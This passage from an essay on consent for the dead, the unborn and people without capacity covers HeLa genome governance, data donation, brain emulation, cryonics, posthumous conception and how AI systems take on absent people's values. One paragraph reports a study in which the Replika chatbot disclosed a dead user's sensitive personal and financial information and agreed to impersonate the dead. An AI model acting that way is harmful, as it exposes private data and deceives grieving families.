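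The family was not choosing freely among the three options. According to Hudson and Collins, the NIH would have found it hard to withhold the data. Scientific American's *Deal Reached with NIH over Henrietta Lacks' Cell Line* reports that Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, was open to leaving the NIH's own study unpublished. But he told the family that nobody could keep the sequence private, since the equivalent of 400 HeLa genomes was already public in pieces and thousands of laboratories could sequence the cells themselves. Some relatives raised the possibility of compensation, but direct payment was not on offer.

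NIH's *HeLa Genome Data Use Agreement* (2013) requires researchers to describe a specific biomedical project and disclose any commercial plans. A working group reviews the request, an advisory committee makes a recommendation, and the NIH director decides. Access lasts a year, and researchers must report on their work, credit Lacks and her family, and not try to contact her relatives. In December 2024, according to *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group Report Findings to the ACD* (Graham and Jorgenson, 2024), three of the group's eight members were family representatives. The group had evaluated 98 requests. The director had approved 91 and refused one, staff had rejected five because the applicants didn't answer questions, and one was awaiting a decision.

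An NIH tally from June 2020 already includes the single refusal, so the director refused nothing in the following four and a half years. Having so few refusals could mean that the family has little power, or that the terms discourage unsuitable applications. Stopping research was also never the family's aim. In NCI at Frederick's *NIH–Lacks Family Partnership Gives Henrietta Lacks' Descendants a Seat at the Table*, Lacks's grandson David Lacks Jr. says that they wanted to know about research beforehand instead of learning about it from the media.

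The representatives can object if a project is not biomedical, but they cannot veto it by themselves. They also cannot stop scientists from growing HeLa cells. According to NIH's *Update to HeLa Cell Whole Genome Sequence Data Submission and Access* (2024), the agreement covers researchers who produce HeLa sequences with NIH support and anyone who wants data from NIH's controlled databases. A privately funded laboratory could sequence the cells and publish the result.

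Lacks's estate later sought money by suing several companies for unjust enrichment, arguing that they had unfairly profited from her cells. *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (Brittain, 2026) reports settlements with Thermo Fisher in 2023, Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris that March, when a case against Ultragenyx was still going on. The Viatris terms are confidential, and PBS's *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells* (2026) reports that the Novartis terms are too. Because these cases were settled, they did not establish that an estate owns a dead person's cells.

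The 2013 agreement did not require a ruling on ownership, and published accounts of the talks focus on what the relatives wanted rather than what Henrietta would have chosen. The relatives had authority because they had their own stake in the genome, which contains information about them, and because scientists had ignored them for decades. Such a stake justifies a say over the conditions of use but doesn't entitle them to consent in her name, and the agreement contains no claim that they did.

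This arrangement would be difficult to copy widely. Hudson and Collins called the situation extraordinary and said they were not setting a precedent, partly because millions of people know the family by name. Families may also disagree about who speaks for them. According to ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's immortal cells*, the estate sued through another grandson, Ron Lacks. He was not among the three representatives in 2024.

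The requirements for named projects, public summaries and yearly reports could still apply to an archive of letters. The one-year limit is harder to apply to AI. When access ends, researchers must destroy the data and nearly everything derived from it. If that includes a trained model, the developer loses the model after a year. If it doesn't, the limit achieves little, because what the model learned from the data stays in use.

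### Donating data before death

People can avoid much of this by donating their data while they are still able to decide. In 2019 Jenny Krutzinna, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued that people should be able to donate their medical records for use after death, much as they donate organs, and drafted an ethical code for such donations. They worried about harm to others and about donors losing control over how researchers use the data. They also opposed using records for research without consent.

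Cunneen and colleagues propose a data-donor card, along with advance data directives and trustees to carry them out. They note that EU law already has a scheme for donating data to public causes, called data altruism, but it does not cover the dead. They would also let people trade their data, which fits poorly with the comparison to organ donation. Data also differs from a kidney, which goes to one patient, because developers can copy it endlessly and it can reveal things about the donor's children. A useful card would therefore let people choose between medical research and commercial products, and between a general model and one trained mainly on their data.

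Conversations with chatbots are a growing part of what people leave behind. Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) reviewed the privacy policies of popular chatbots in *Dead Men Tell No Tales* and found that companies mostly handle death at the account level. They also tried legacy requests on ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot. ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead user or disclose personal data, but indicated that someone with account access could delete the history without proving the death. Replika disclosed sensitive personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the dead. These results are preliminary, and a chatbot's answer may not match what the company's support staff would do.

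Van Kempen and colleagues want companies to delete a dead user's data and remove its influence from models, let heirs the user chose control or sell the data, and use it only for purposes the user agreed to. The heirs' control can conflict with the user's limits. If a father agreed only to medical research, inheriting his conversations should not entitle his daughter to sell them to an advertiser.

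### A letter with two people in it

For thirty years the father wrote to an old friend, Nora, about her drinking and her failing marriage, and he kept copies. His children, who now own the copyright in his words, agree to let the company fine-tune a model on all his letters. Nora, who is still alive, objects.

Copyright gives Nora little help. She owns the physical letters he sent her and the copyright in her replies, but not the copyright in his letters. Data protection law gives her a stronger case in Europe, because she is alive and her drinking is health information, which the company would normally need her explicit consent to use. In much of the United States, she would have to rely on narrower privacy laws or on a promise of confidentiality. Whatever the law, the children can't waive her claim to keep her own secrets private.

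The company could reply that biographers write about living people all the time, and that few honest biographies would exist if every friend had a veto. But a biographer chooses which passages to print and can show them to Nora first, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a fine-tuned model might reveal to the daughter or anyone else she lets use it.

Nora should be able to keep her replies and everything about her private life out of the training data, but not the father's letters to other people about his own childhood. Changing her name would not be enough, because the daughter would recognise her at once. Leaving this material out would give the model less information about a friendship that mattered to him, which is a real loss. If a developer wanted the same letters for a general model, the risk to Nora would be smaller, but leaving them out would also be a smaller loss.

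Relatives can't be left out of a genome in this way. A daughter has half her father's DNA, so if she publishes his genome, she also reveals something about her brother and about descendants who don't exist yet. The Lacks arrangement, which gives relatives a share in decisions, is a better model than giving every relative a veto, which would let one cousin stop useful research, or giving them no say, which would let one heir expose them all. Access that expires also leaves later generations some room to change the terms.

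### When a rule can replace a proxy

A hospital wants to train a model to spot strokes on 200,000 old brain scans, 30,000 of them from patients who have since died. Many of their estates closed years ago. If the hospital used a dead patient's scans only when it could find an executor who agreed, it would exclude many patients who left no will. Such patients are more often poor, and the model might work worst for people like them. Voluntary donation, which Krutzinna and colleagues prefer, may help with future patients, but those who have already died can no longer donate their scans.

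A public-interest rule can replace a proxy's permission here if an independent board approves the project, the hospital removes identifying details and leaves out anyone who refused, and the developer tests the model for memorised material. The same reasoning can apply to training a general model on old published writing, because the writers chose to address strangers and the model has little to do with any one of them. The reasoning is weaker for private letters, whose writers made no such choice, so an archive that can find the heirs should ask them.

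Fine-tuning a model on one person's archive requires a proxy's permission. The benefit usually goes to a family or a company rather than the public, and a company with only one family to ask can't claim that asking is impracticable. If the person is dead, the proxies are the copyright owners, who should also consider what the person wanted. For someone like Ruth, the proxy is a surrogate with power over the records, who has to show that the training is in her interests.

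Sometimes neither a rule nor a proxy is enough. If the father wrote "never feed my letters to a machine", his children may have no good reason to override him, even if they own the copyright. They also can't consent on Nora's behalf to the use of what she shared in confidence. Similarly, a board's approval of a stroke model doesn't cover a chatbot that learns from the same patients' notes and answers as if it were them.

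## Emulating a whole mind and the consent of the one who wakes

Whole-mind emulation would need a scan that records how individual cells connect throughout the brain, and a computer that runs a model of those connections. Hospital scans cannot show that level of detail. If emulation worked, the model might have experiences of its own, and nobody could ask for its consent until it was already running.

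The daughter's company can build a replica of her father from a phone full of messages. An emulation would copy the brain that produced those messages, which no amount of text can supply. Nobody preserved the father's brain, so she can never have more than a replica.

### From a preserved brain to a running model

Emulating a dead person would take four steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the proteins in place, then cool the brain with enough antifreeze to stop ice from forming.
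2. Scan it. They cut the brain into extremely thin slices and image each one with an electron microscope, which destroys the brain.
3. Reconstruct the wiring. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and counts its synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The resulting map is a connectome.
4. Run the model. A computer gives each neuron a voltage that changes when other neurons signal to it and leaks away in between. At a certain threshold the neuron fires and sends signals of its own.

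The first step is the most advanced. In 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a whole pig brain this way, and Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, urged doctors to develop the method into a reliable procedure for terminally ill patients.

Mapping has gone furthest in insects. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, covering a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains in this detail. In 2025, the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with recordings of activity in about 75,000 of its neurons. A year earlier,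 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of a similar volume of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole human brain would need about a million times that.

Simulating a brain from its wiring map is harder than making the map. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that the company Eon Systems had used a fly's connectome to control a simulated body, with 91% "behavior accuracy". The neuron model behind it is very simple. If neuron A has n synapses onto neuron B, then each time A fires it pushes B's voltage up or down with a strength of c × n, where c is the same across the whole brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that researchers chose c by trial and error. The wiring map doesn't supply the exact strength of each synapse, its delay or the electrical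 properties of each neuron. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. Eon Systems also calls the project a work in progress in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, neuroscientists at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill et al., 2026) reports that they trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. Lifelike behaviour therefore does not prove that a company has copied a brain, even if the emulation it shows a family laughs at the right jokes.

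The latest survey of the field is the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues. According to its *Press & Media* page, the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is probably a few decades away. But people are already having their brains preserved, so they are already signing some of the permissions that matter.

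### Damaged minds that cannot refuse

Nobody knows whether an emulation would have experiences. If it feels nothing, only the person scanned and the living have anything at stake. If it has experiences, it needs protection too. Many supporters of emulation think a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports the objection that consciousness may instead need the particular chemistry of neurons. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with a brain.

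Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a cautious rule: assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it came from, and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the emulated mouse's tail, and researchers should give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. A human emulation should get the same care as a human.

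Sandberg expects early human emulations to go wrong. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he warns that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to care for. He argues that if it would be wrong to end the life of a biological person in the same condition, it would be wrong to delete the emulation. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his worry that laboratories could have many emulation "patients" who need a lot of resources and have no realistic hope of a cure. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a talk in which he pointed out that some emulations might be unable to express a wish at all.

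Engineers can pause an emulation, which doctors cannot do to a patient. Pausing stops any suffering and leaves time to look for a repair. But a pause that nobody intends to end is hard to distinguish from death. Sandberg leaves open whether storing a damaged emulation while building a better one would be acceptable.

English research rules require researchers to stop at any sign of objection, but this would protect an emulation only if it could give such a sign. A patient who cannot speak may still pull an arm away, but an emulation has only the outputs that engineers connect. Engineers should therefore give it a way to object before assigning it any tasks.

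### What the original can authorise

Suppose Clara, the novelist, had her brain preserved and left a directive allowing one emulation of her. What she can authorise depends on whether the person who wakes is Clara or someone else.

On one theory, a person survives as long as her memories, character and intentions continue, so the emulation is Clara. Her directive then works like consent to an operation. It allows others to scan her brain and start the emulation while she is unconscious, but once she is awake and able to decide, she can change her mind. The directive keeps its force only if she wakes without the capacity to decide, in which case the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser about earlier and later wishes applies to her as it does to Ruth.

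On another theory, Clara died and somebody new woke up with her memories. Clara's directive waives her own claims, such as those over her brain and the secrets in it, but not the new person's. The new person will remember signing the directive, so she may believe it binds her, and the company has every reason to encourage that belief. Her enthusiasm for being emulated would not settle who she is, because a faithful emulation of someone who was keen to survive by emulation would, by definition, still be keen on it, as a respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) points out. But if she can freely refuse and agrees to continue, she has given real consent of her own.

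Third, the company might run several copies. *Replication Ethics* (2017) assumes, to simplify its discussion, that they would all keep the original's identity. Some supporters of emulation believe instead that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, whose termination would be a death. In either case, each copy can withdraw only for herself.

Could Clara agree in advance that the company may make ten copies of her and later delete nine? If all ten are Clara, deleting one after an hour might be like losing an hour's memories, which Sandberg describes as a partial death that may not be as bad as ordinary death. The comparison is much less convincing after a year, when each copy has a half-written novel and friends the others have never met.

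The company could not find out which theory is right by testing the emulation's behaviour, because the emulation would act the same way whichever theory was true. The safest policy is to require Clara's directive before starting the emulation and the emulation's own agreement before continuing.

### The objection to starting anyone

In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that even ordinary parents impose harm on a child without the child's consent. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to save him from drowning, because this prevents a greater harm, but nobody may break his arm merely to give him a benefit. In her best-known example, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane as gifts to the people on an island, and one bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man may end up glad of the gold, but he never agreed to the risk, and the rich man owes him an apology and compensation.

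Creating someone exposes them to pain, grief and death for the sake of benefits they would not have missed. It is not a rescue, because someone who does not exist is in no danger. Shiffrin also doubts that parents can rely on what the child would have agreed to, because nobody suffers if they don't have the child, the harms of life may be severe, the child cannot escape them without great hardship, and the parents' guess is not based on anything about this particular child.

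The last point is weaker for an emulation, because Clara's friends know a good deal about what she enjoyed. The point about escape may be stronger. An emulation could perhaps end its existence painlessly, but only if whoever controls the computer lets it.

One reply is that most people are glad to be alive, and that the good in their lives outweighs the harm. Shiffrin can answer that the man with the broken arm is also glad to have the gold. A more persuasive reply is that if creating a person without consent were enough to wrong them, nearly every parent in history would have wronged their children. Most people would sooner reject one of Shiffrin's premises than accept this. Shiffrin herself does not conclude that having children is always wrong, but she thinks parents take on responsibility for the harm.

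*When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (Steinbock and McClamrock, 1994) bases the limits on a principle of parental responsibility instead. On this view, the missing consent matters less than the life the creator can offer. An emulation's prospects are poor by this standard. Chomanski compares its dependence to that of a very small child, except that the emulation might have an adult's mind and never outgrow the dependence. Anyone with access to the system could erase, alter or secretly copy it.

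Chomanski does not think this rules out creating emulations. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to bring a frozen embryo to life, but with a device inside it that lets him change the child's personality or kill the child at will. Balthasar could accept if everyone in his world could be trusted to act justly, but accepting would be wrong in a world of cruel people. Because the answer depends on whether anyone will exploit the power, Chomanski wants institutions that prevent this, and he prefers many competing ones to a single central authority. Competition would help an emulation that could move to a different host, but somebody outside the computer would have to arrange the move.

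The parenthood reply also applies only to people who take on something like a parent's duties, and a publisher who wants a novel finished has not offered to take them on.

If the emulation is Clara herself, Shiffrin's argument may instead support starting it. Starting it would bring Clara back from death, which looks more like pulling a drowning man from the water than dropping gold on him.

### Children of the dead

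Courts have long dealt with posthumous conception, which creates a person from what someone left behind. In 1995 Stephen Blood fell into a coma with meningitis, and doctors took sperm from him at the request of his wife, Diane. The couple had been trying for a child, and she said they had discussed this kind of situation. But UK law required his written consent before anyone could store or use the sperm, and he had not given it. In 1997 the Court of Appeal held that she could not have the treatment in the UK, but that the regulator had not properly considered her right under European law to seek it in another member state. The regulator then let her take the sperm to Belgium, and she had two sons.

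The rule requiring written consent can be harsh, since Diane Blood may well have been right about what her husband wanted. Its defenders can point out that the main witness to a dead man's wishes is often the person who wants the child. In 2022 the High Court relaxed the rule for Ted Jennings, who wanted a surrogate to carry an embryo he had created with his late wife. She had not consented to this in writing, but the judge found that the clinic's form had not given her a proper opportunity to do so, and that she would have agreed.

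That year the parents of a 22-year-old man who was dying after a stroke asked the Court of Protection to let doctors collect his sperm. The court refused. Many young men hope to have children, but they usually hope to be alive to raise them, and there was no good evidence that he would have wanted to become a father after his death.

Israel has been more willing to presume consent. Guidelines from 2003 let a dead man's partner use his sperm on the assumption that he would have wanted her to have his child, unless there is evidence that he would not. They did not give his parents the same standing, although some courts have sided with parents. In 2019 a New York judge let the parents of Peter Zhu, a military cadet who died after a skiing accident, decide what to do with his sperm. The judge relied on evidence of what Zhu would have wanted, including his plans to have children.

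Even places that are more permissive about posthumous conception generally look for the dead person's wishes, real or presumed. A partner's or parent's longing is usually not enough, because it would be just as strong if the man had hated the idea. This is a bigger problem with emulation, because a widow may want her husband back even more than she wants his child, and an emulation would expose all his private memories, while a child inherits only half his genes. Emulation should therefore require, at minimum, the person's specific written consent.

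Under UK law, a clinic needs the dead man's signed consent, but it must also consider the welfare of any child who may be born, which his consent does not settle.

The comparison with having a child fails in other ways. An emulation might remember being the person it was copied from and believe that it agreed to finish that person's work, whereas a child has no such memory of being its father. A child also grows up with at least one person legally bound to look after it and can eventually leave, while an emulation might wake as an adult with no legal parent and no recognised legal status. If the emulation is the dead person, the closest comparison is resuscitation, for which doctors don't require signed consent.

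### Preserved brains and their keepers

Cryonics organisations already store several hundred people, or just their heads, at very low temperatures. The law treats these people as dead. In 1992 a California court rejected a claim by Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, who wanted others to help preserve him before the tumour destroyed his brain. In the United States, customers typically donate their bodies under anatomical gift laws and sign a contract for storage.

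Courts have sometimes upheld such arrangements against relatives. Orville Richardson of Iowa signed up with Alcor, an Arizona cryonics organisation, but his brother and sister buried him. In 2010 an appeals court ordered them to cooperate in digging up his body so that Alcor could take it. In 2016 an English judge let the mother of a dying 14-year-old girl carry out the girl's wish for cryonic preservation, despite her father's reservations. Neither case was about starting an emulation.

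Cryonics paperwork mostly covers preparing, cooling and storing the body, and the risk that none of it will work. It may also give the organisation discretion over revival. But a woman who signed in 1990 and expected doctors to repair her body did not clearly consent to being emulated on a computer. Even practitioners disagree about whether emulation would be genuine revival. Preserving a brain, scanning it and running the result are separate acts, and a directive should address each one.

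Some wealthy customers also set up revival trusts, which hold their money until they are revived. Several American states let trusts last for centuries or forever, which makes this possible in principle. If the money is for "me, if I am revived", the trustees will have to decide whether an emulation counts. If they decide it doesn't, someone could wake with no way to pay for the electricity that keeps her running. Two emulations might also claim the same fund. A better clause would support anyone created from the customer's brain, whether or not she is the same person as the customer.

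If the technology existed, a later custodian could probably start an emulation with only the brain or the scan. Custodians also change. In the 1970s the money ran out at a vault in Chatsworth, California, and the bodies inside thawed. A modern organisation in financial trouble might be tempted to sell the brains it holds rather than let them thaw. A scan is even harder to protect, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

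Without a directive that clearly allows emulation, the custodian should keep the brain safe and not scan it. A custodian might argue that these people paid to live again, and that leaving them in storage once emulation works would be like refusing to wake a patient from a coma. This is a serious argument if an emulation really is the same person. But a well-preserved brain can be scanned later, while scanning it too early would destroy the only original and might produce a damaged mind.

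A surrogate for a living person has even less discretion. A destructive scan would kill someone like Ruth, so Daniel could not authorise it on her behalf. Sandberg likens scanning even a willing person to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

### Clara asks to stop

Suppose Clara's directive permits one emulation to run for one year to finish her last novel, and a publisher pays for the computers. The emulation asks to stop on the third day.

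The work should stop immediately. Somebody then has to find out whether she wants to stop writing, to be paused for a while, or to stop existing. The last of these calls for much more care than the others.

| If the emulation is... | Whose word governs | What the directive still does |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | Hers, as Clara's latest decision | Guides others if she cannot decide |
| A new person | Hers, because Clara had no authority over her life | Limits what others may do with Clara's brain and secrets |
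| One of several copies | Each copy's, for herself alone | Forbids every copy after the first |
| A system without experiences | Clara's | Permits the full year |

Under Sandberg's cautious rule, the publisher cannot simply assume that the last row applies, though it will be tempted to, because that is the only row in which the book gets finished.

A better argument for the publisher is that Clara foresaw this. Writers often want to give up, and she may have signed the directive to hold herself to the task, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. But a living novelist who breaks a contract may have to return the advance, and no court will force her to finish the book. Even Dworkin thinks a competent person's most recent decision should prevail. The publisher would have to show that the emulation lacks capacity, and her asking to stop is not evidence that she does. Even if she did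 lack capacity, she would be in Ruth's position, and her distress would be reason enough to stop work that mainly benefits others.

The publisher could also use the technology to get around a refusal. It could restore the emulation saved on the first morning, hand her the latest pages and let her write until she asks to stop on the third day, then do it again. Filling the year would take about 122 restarts, and none of the emulations would remember the earlier requests to stop. The publisher could also run her a hundred times faster than a human brain, so that one calendar year felt like a century to her. Clara should therefore forbid restarts and measure the year by the time the emulation experiences.

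If the emulation finishes the novel, she may ask to keep going when the year ends. On the first two models, Clara's time limit doesn't entitle the publisher to delete the emulation, just as it didn't entitle the publisher to keep her working on the third day. Anyone who starts her has to be ready to support her for much longer than a year, and should have the money in place beforehand.

The emulation needs a surrogate from the start because she may wake confused and cannot call a lawyer or switch herself off. The publisher decides what she sees and whether anyone outside hears her requests. Clara's trustees are poor candidates because they serve her descendants, who would earn royalties from the finished novel. The surrogate should be independent of the publisher and the trustees, and should be able to read the system's logs, pause the run, block edits and copies, and move her to another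 host. The surrogate should hand decisions over to the emulation as she shows that she can make them herself, perhaps within the first hour.

No court has appointed a surrogate for an emulation, and a judge might doubt that an emulation is a person who can have one. Clara can work around this with a directive that allows anyone to start the emulation only if a suitable person has accepted appointment as its surrogate, and that gives the surrogate control of the money for the computers.

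## Encoding the preferences of absent people in AI systems

An AI system can act on Clara's values without imitating her voice or emulating her brain. Suppose a system learns from Clara's letters what she admired in a manuscript, and a literary foundation uses it to choose which young writers receive grants. The applicants may not know that she influenced the result.

An absent person can have three roles in a decision like this. Clara supplies evidence if the foundation learns from her letters what good writing looks like. She has a voice if someone must put her view to the foundation and the foundation must consider it. She has authority if the foundation must do what she decided, perhaps because she left it money only for novelists. The letters alone are only evidence, because they show what she valued but not that she agreed to let a machine choose writers on that basis.

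### How values get into a system

A language model first picks up values from its training text. In learning to predict what people wrote, it also learns what they praised, excused and condemned. Many of those writers are dead, and their writing can serve only as evidence of what they valued. They are also unrepresentative of past people, because most people who have ever lived could not write. The text may include what someone with dementia wrote years ago. The unborn have written nothing, so the text contains only other people's guesses about them.

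Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that no amount of text showing what people believe and choose can settle how a system should behave, because those beliefs and choices may be mistaken. A developer who lets a system learn from human conduct still has to decide whose conduct to include.

Developers then adjust the model with ratings. A worker compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In a common formula, the chance that the worker picks answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

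The raters are alive and able to agree to the work, so their ratings leave out the dead, the unborn and most people without capacity, unless a rater happens to think of them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not what they want for themselves. Even the raters therefore have little authority, because their ratings are evidence about a standard that the company chose. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the power of AI companies to set such standards for the whole world as "private, unaccountable sovereignty".

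Companies also write down principles and train models to follow them. In 2023 Anthropic published a list for its model Claude that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the committee that drafted the declaration, died in 1962. She and her colleagues come closer to having a voice than the writers of the training text, because Anthropic borrowed from a document they addressed to the world. But they were writing mainly about how governments should treat people, and Gabriel notes that it is unclear how such rights translate into guidance for a machine. The principles have authority over Claude only because Anthropic adopted them. A company can also include a principle about considering later generations, which may protect the unborn but does not give them a voice.

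An agent tuned to one person can give her a larger role when she is absent. It may learn from decades of her decisions, and any instructions she wrote for it can influence what it does. However well the agent has learned, her authority depends on the law and on what she signed. If Ruth, at 68, had trained an agent to choose her meals and outings, it would give Daniel useful evidence of her preferences now. He would still have to make the decisions she can't make and consider how she reacts today.

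### Extrapolating what the living would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for an AI system far more capable than any human. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision from his "volition", which is box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

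The system would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agree. It would be cautious about a wish that it could not predict reliably, that contradicted itself, or that the person could not understand today. In judging agreement, it would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%.

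Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the people alive when the system is built, who numbered about six billion in 2004. It takes account of the unborn through the preferences of those people. Yudkowsky thinks some key decisions rightly belong to the living, although later generations may reconsider those decisions.

He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, though he does not discuss extrapolating the dead. His question is about the system's programmers, who might want to inspect the outcome before letting the system run. He imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and says even most abolitionists among them would recoil from interracial marriage. Programmers who could reject any future that shocked them might make the same mistake, but without any veto they might let a disaster happen. He therefore leaves open the possibility of a single judge with an off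 switch.

People with Alzheimer's disease are a hard case for him. If the system extrapolated each person's wishes separately, it might find no wish for what most other people would consider rescue. He therefore prefers a collective result, in which other people's wishes can protect them. Disability-rights advocates could object that this lets the majority define what rescue means.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page about the proposal, explains why it leaves out the dead. The living are a simple group to agree on, and they can include the dead later if their extrapolated wishes favour it. The page adds that the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". It includes young children, isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients who could be revived. Clara might therefore get a share in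 the decision because her brain is preserved, while her buried grandmother would not.

This is a reason for the living to avoid a fight, but it does little to show what anyone owes the dead. A commenter on the page doubts that this approach would even prevent the fight, because an old-fashioned person could demand equal weight for everyone who ever lived, and a parent of many children could demand weight for future generations.

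Yudkowsky has had reservations about the idea from the start, writing in 2004 that he might scrap it within a year. Arbital describes it as far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI. In a note added in 2023, he accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of settling disagreements, in which people bargain and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. The objection was that if 1% of people truly wanted to create hell for everyone else, the rest might surrender almost everything to avoid a 1% chance of it. He added that people of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement the proposal anyway.

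Even a perfect version would produce only hypothetical consent, calculated for billions of people at once. It might respect what they care about most deeply, but it would not give them the final say. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this and writes that the result would have no moral authority.

### Concern for the unborn, and rules for roles

Gabriel warns that any system that takes its values from the preferences of the living protects later people only as far as the living care about them. That concern probably fades with distance in time. A woman may care a great deal about a grandchild born in 2050 and hardly at all about a stranger born in 2400. Gabriel would rather base the protection on the value future people have in themselves. He also argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept, because nobody can expect everyone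 to agree on one true moral theory.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that the set of preferences a group shares shrinks rapidly as the group grows. Adding the dead and the unborn to the living would shrink that set further and make shared principles even harder to find.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road, instead of treating preferences as the target. The people with a stake in the system, they argue, should negotiate those standards. One advantage for absent people is that nobody has to guess their preferences. An AI system that manages a family trust can follow a rule against favouring today's beneficiaries over later ones, as human trustees already do, without knowing what a descendant born in 2090 will like.

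The negotiation is the weak point because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely partly on self-interest, since each party gains from cooperating and loses if others withdraw. People born in 2090 cannot withdraw from anything today, so the others have no self-interested reason to make concessions to them. They suggest that parties could use the standards people would hypothetically agree to, and that some groups could have a veto, such as copyright holders over the copying of their work. The father's children could use that veto because they own his copyrights. People not yet born would need a living person to use a veto for them, and they could not choose that person.

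### Simulated people at the table

Software could also speak for people who cannot attend. Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, call this "AI Voice" and suggest it for future generations and the natural environment. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that followed a student assembly on sustainability live, invented characters whose views were missing, and suggested questions they might ask. These characters were often local business owners and university maintenance staff. Students in an earlier assembly had struggled to play such characters themselves.

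The students could have checked the tool's work by telephoning a local business owner, but nobody can check a simulation of someone born in 2090 that way. The available evidence does not suggest that a simulation can be trusted unchecked. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared AI agents with the members of a real Korean panel that met in 2017 to consider whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. It found that a simulated debate can look like deliberation without matching the population's opinions, and that neither looking like deliberation nor matching those opinions shows that the agents change their positions because of one another's arguments. *AGORA* (2026) lists other known faults, including characters that drift during a conversation. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) adds that language models may be poor at representing how values change, a doubt that matters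 most for the unborn, because the models learn from the text of particular present-day cultures.

The more modest systems offer evidence and leave the decision to people. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that argue about a policy from the viewpoints of different groups, so that officials receive each group's reasons instead of a single recommendation. An agent playing a resident of 2090, for example, could usefully remind officials that a sea wall would need replacing by then, but the minutes would be misleading if they recorded the agent's support for a plan as the support of future residents.

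*Habermolt* (2026) sets a stricter test for an agent that represents someone. The person must write the agent's input and be able to inspect and correct what the agent said while the person was away. A simulated resident of 2090 fails this test, because the real residents can't correct it until long after the decision.

### Whether the dead may rule

Fixing people's values in a system that outlives them revives a dispute from the time of the French Revolution. In 1790 Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. He thought each person's stock of reason was small and people did better to draw on what nations had learned over centuries. Thomas Paine replied in 1791 that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the generations before it, and he called government from beyond the grave a tyranny.

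In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that laws and constitutions should expire after 19 years. He had estimated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about that time. Madison answered that regular expiry would make property insecure, and that some debts, such as those incurred to fight off an invasion, benefit the people who later repay them.

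Burke's argument is a good reason to treat the judgment of the dead as evidence. A rule that has lasted for centuries, such as the rule that an accused person may answer the charge, may guard against dangers that the living have forgotten. It doesn't follow that the living must keep a rule after they have understood the reasons for it and found them wrong. Burke could reply that revolutionaries always believe they have understood the reasons. That is a reason for them to go slowly, but it doesn't oblige them to obey the dead.

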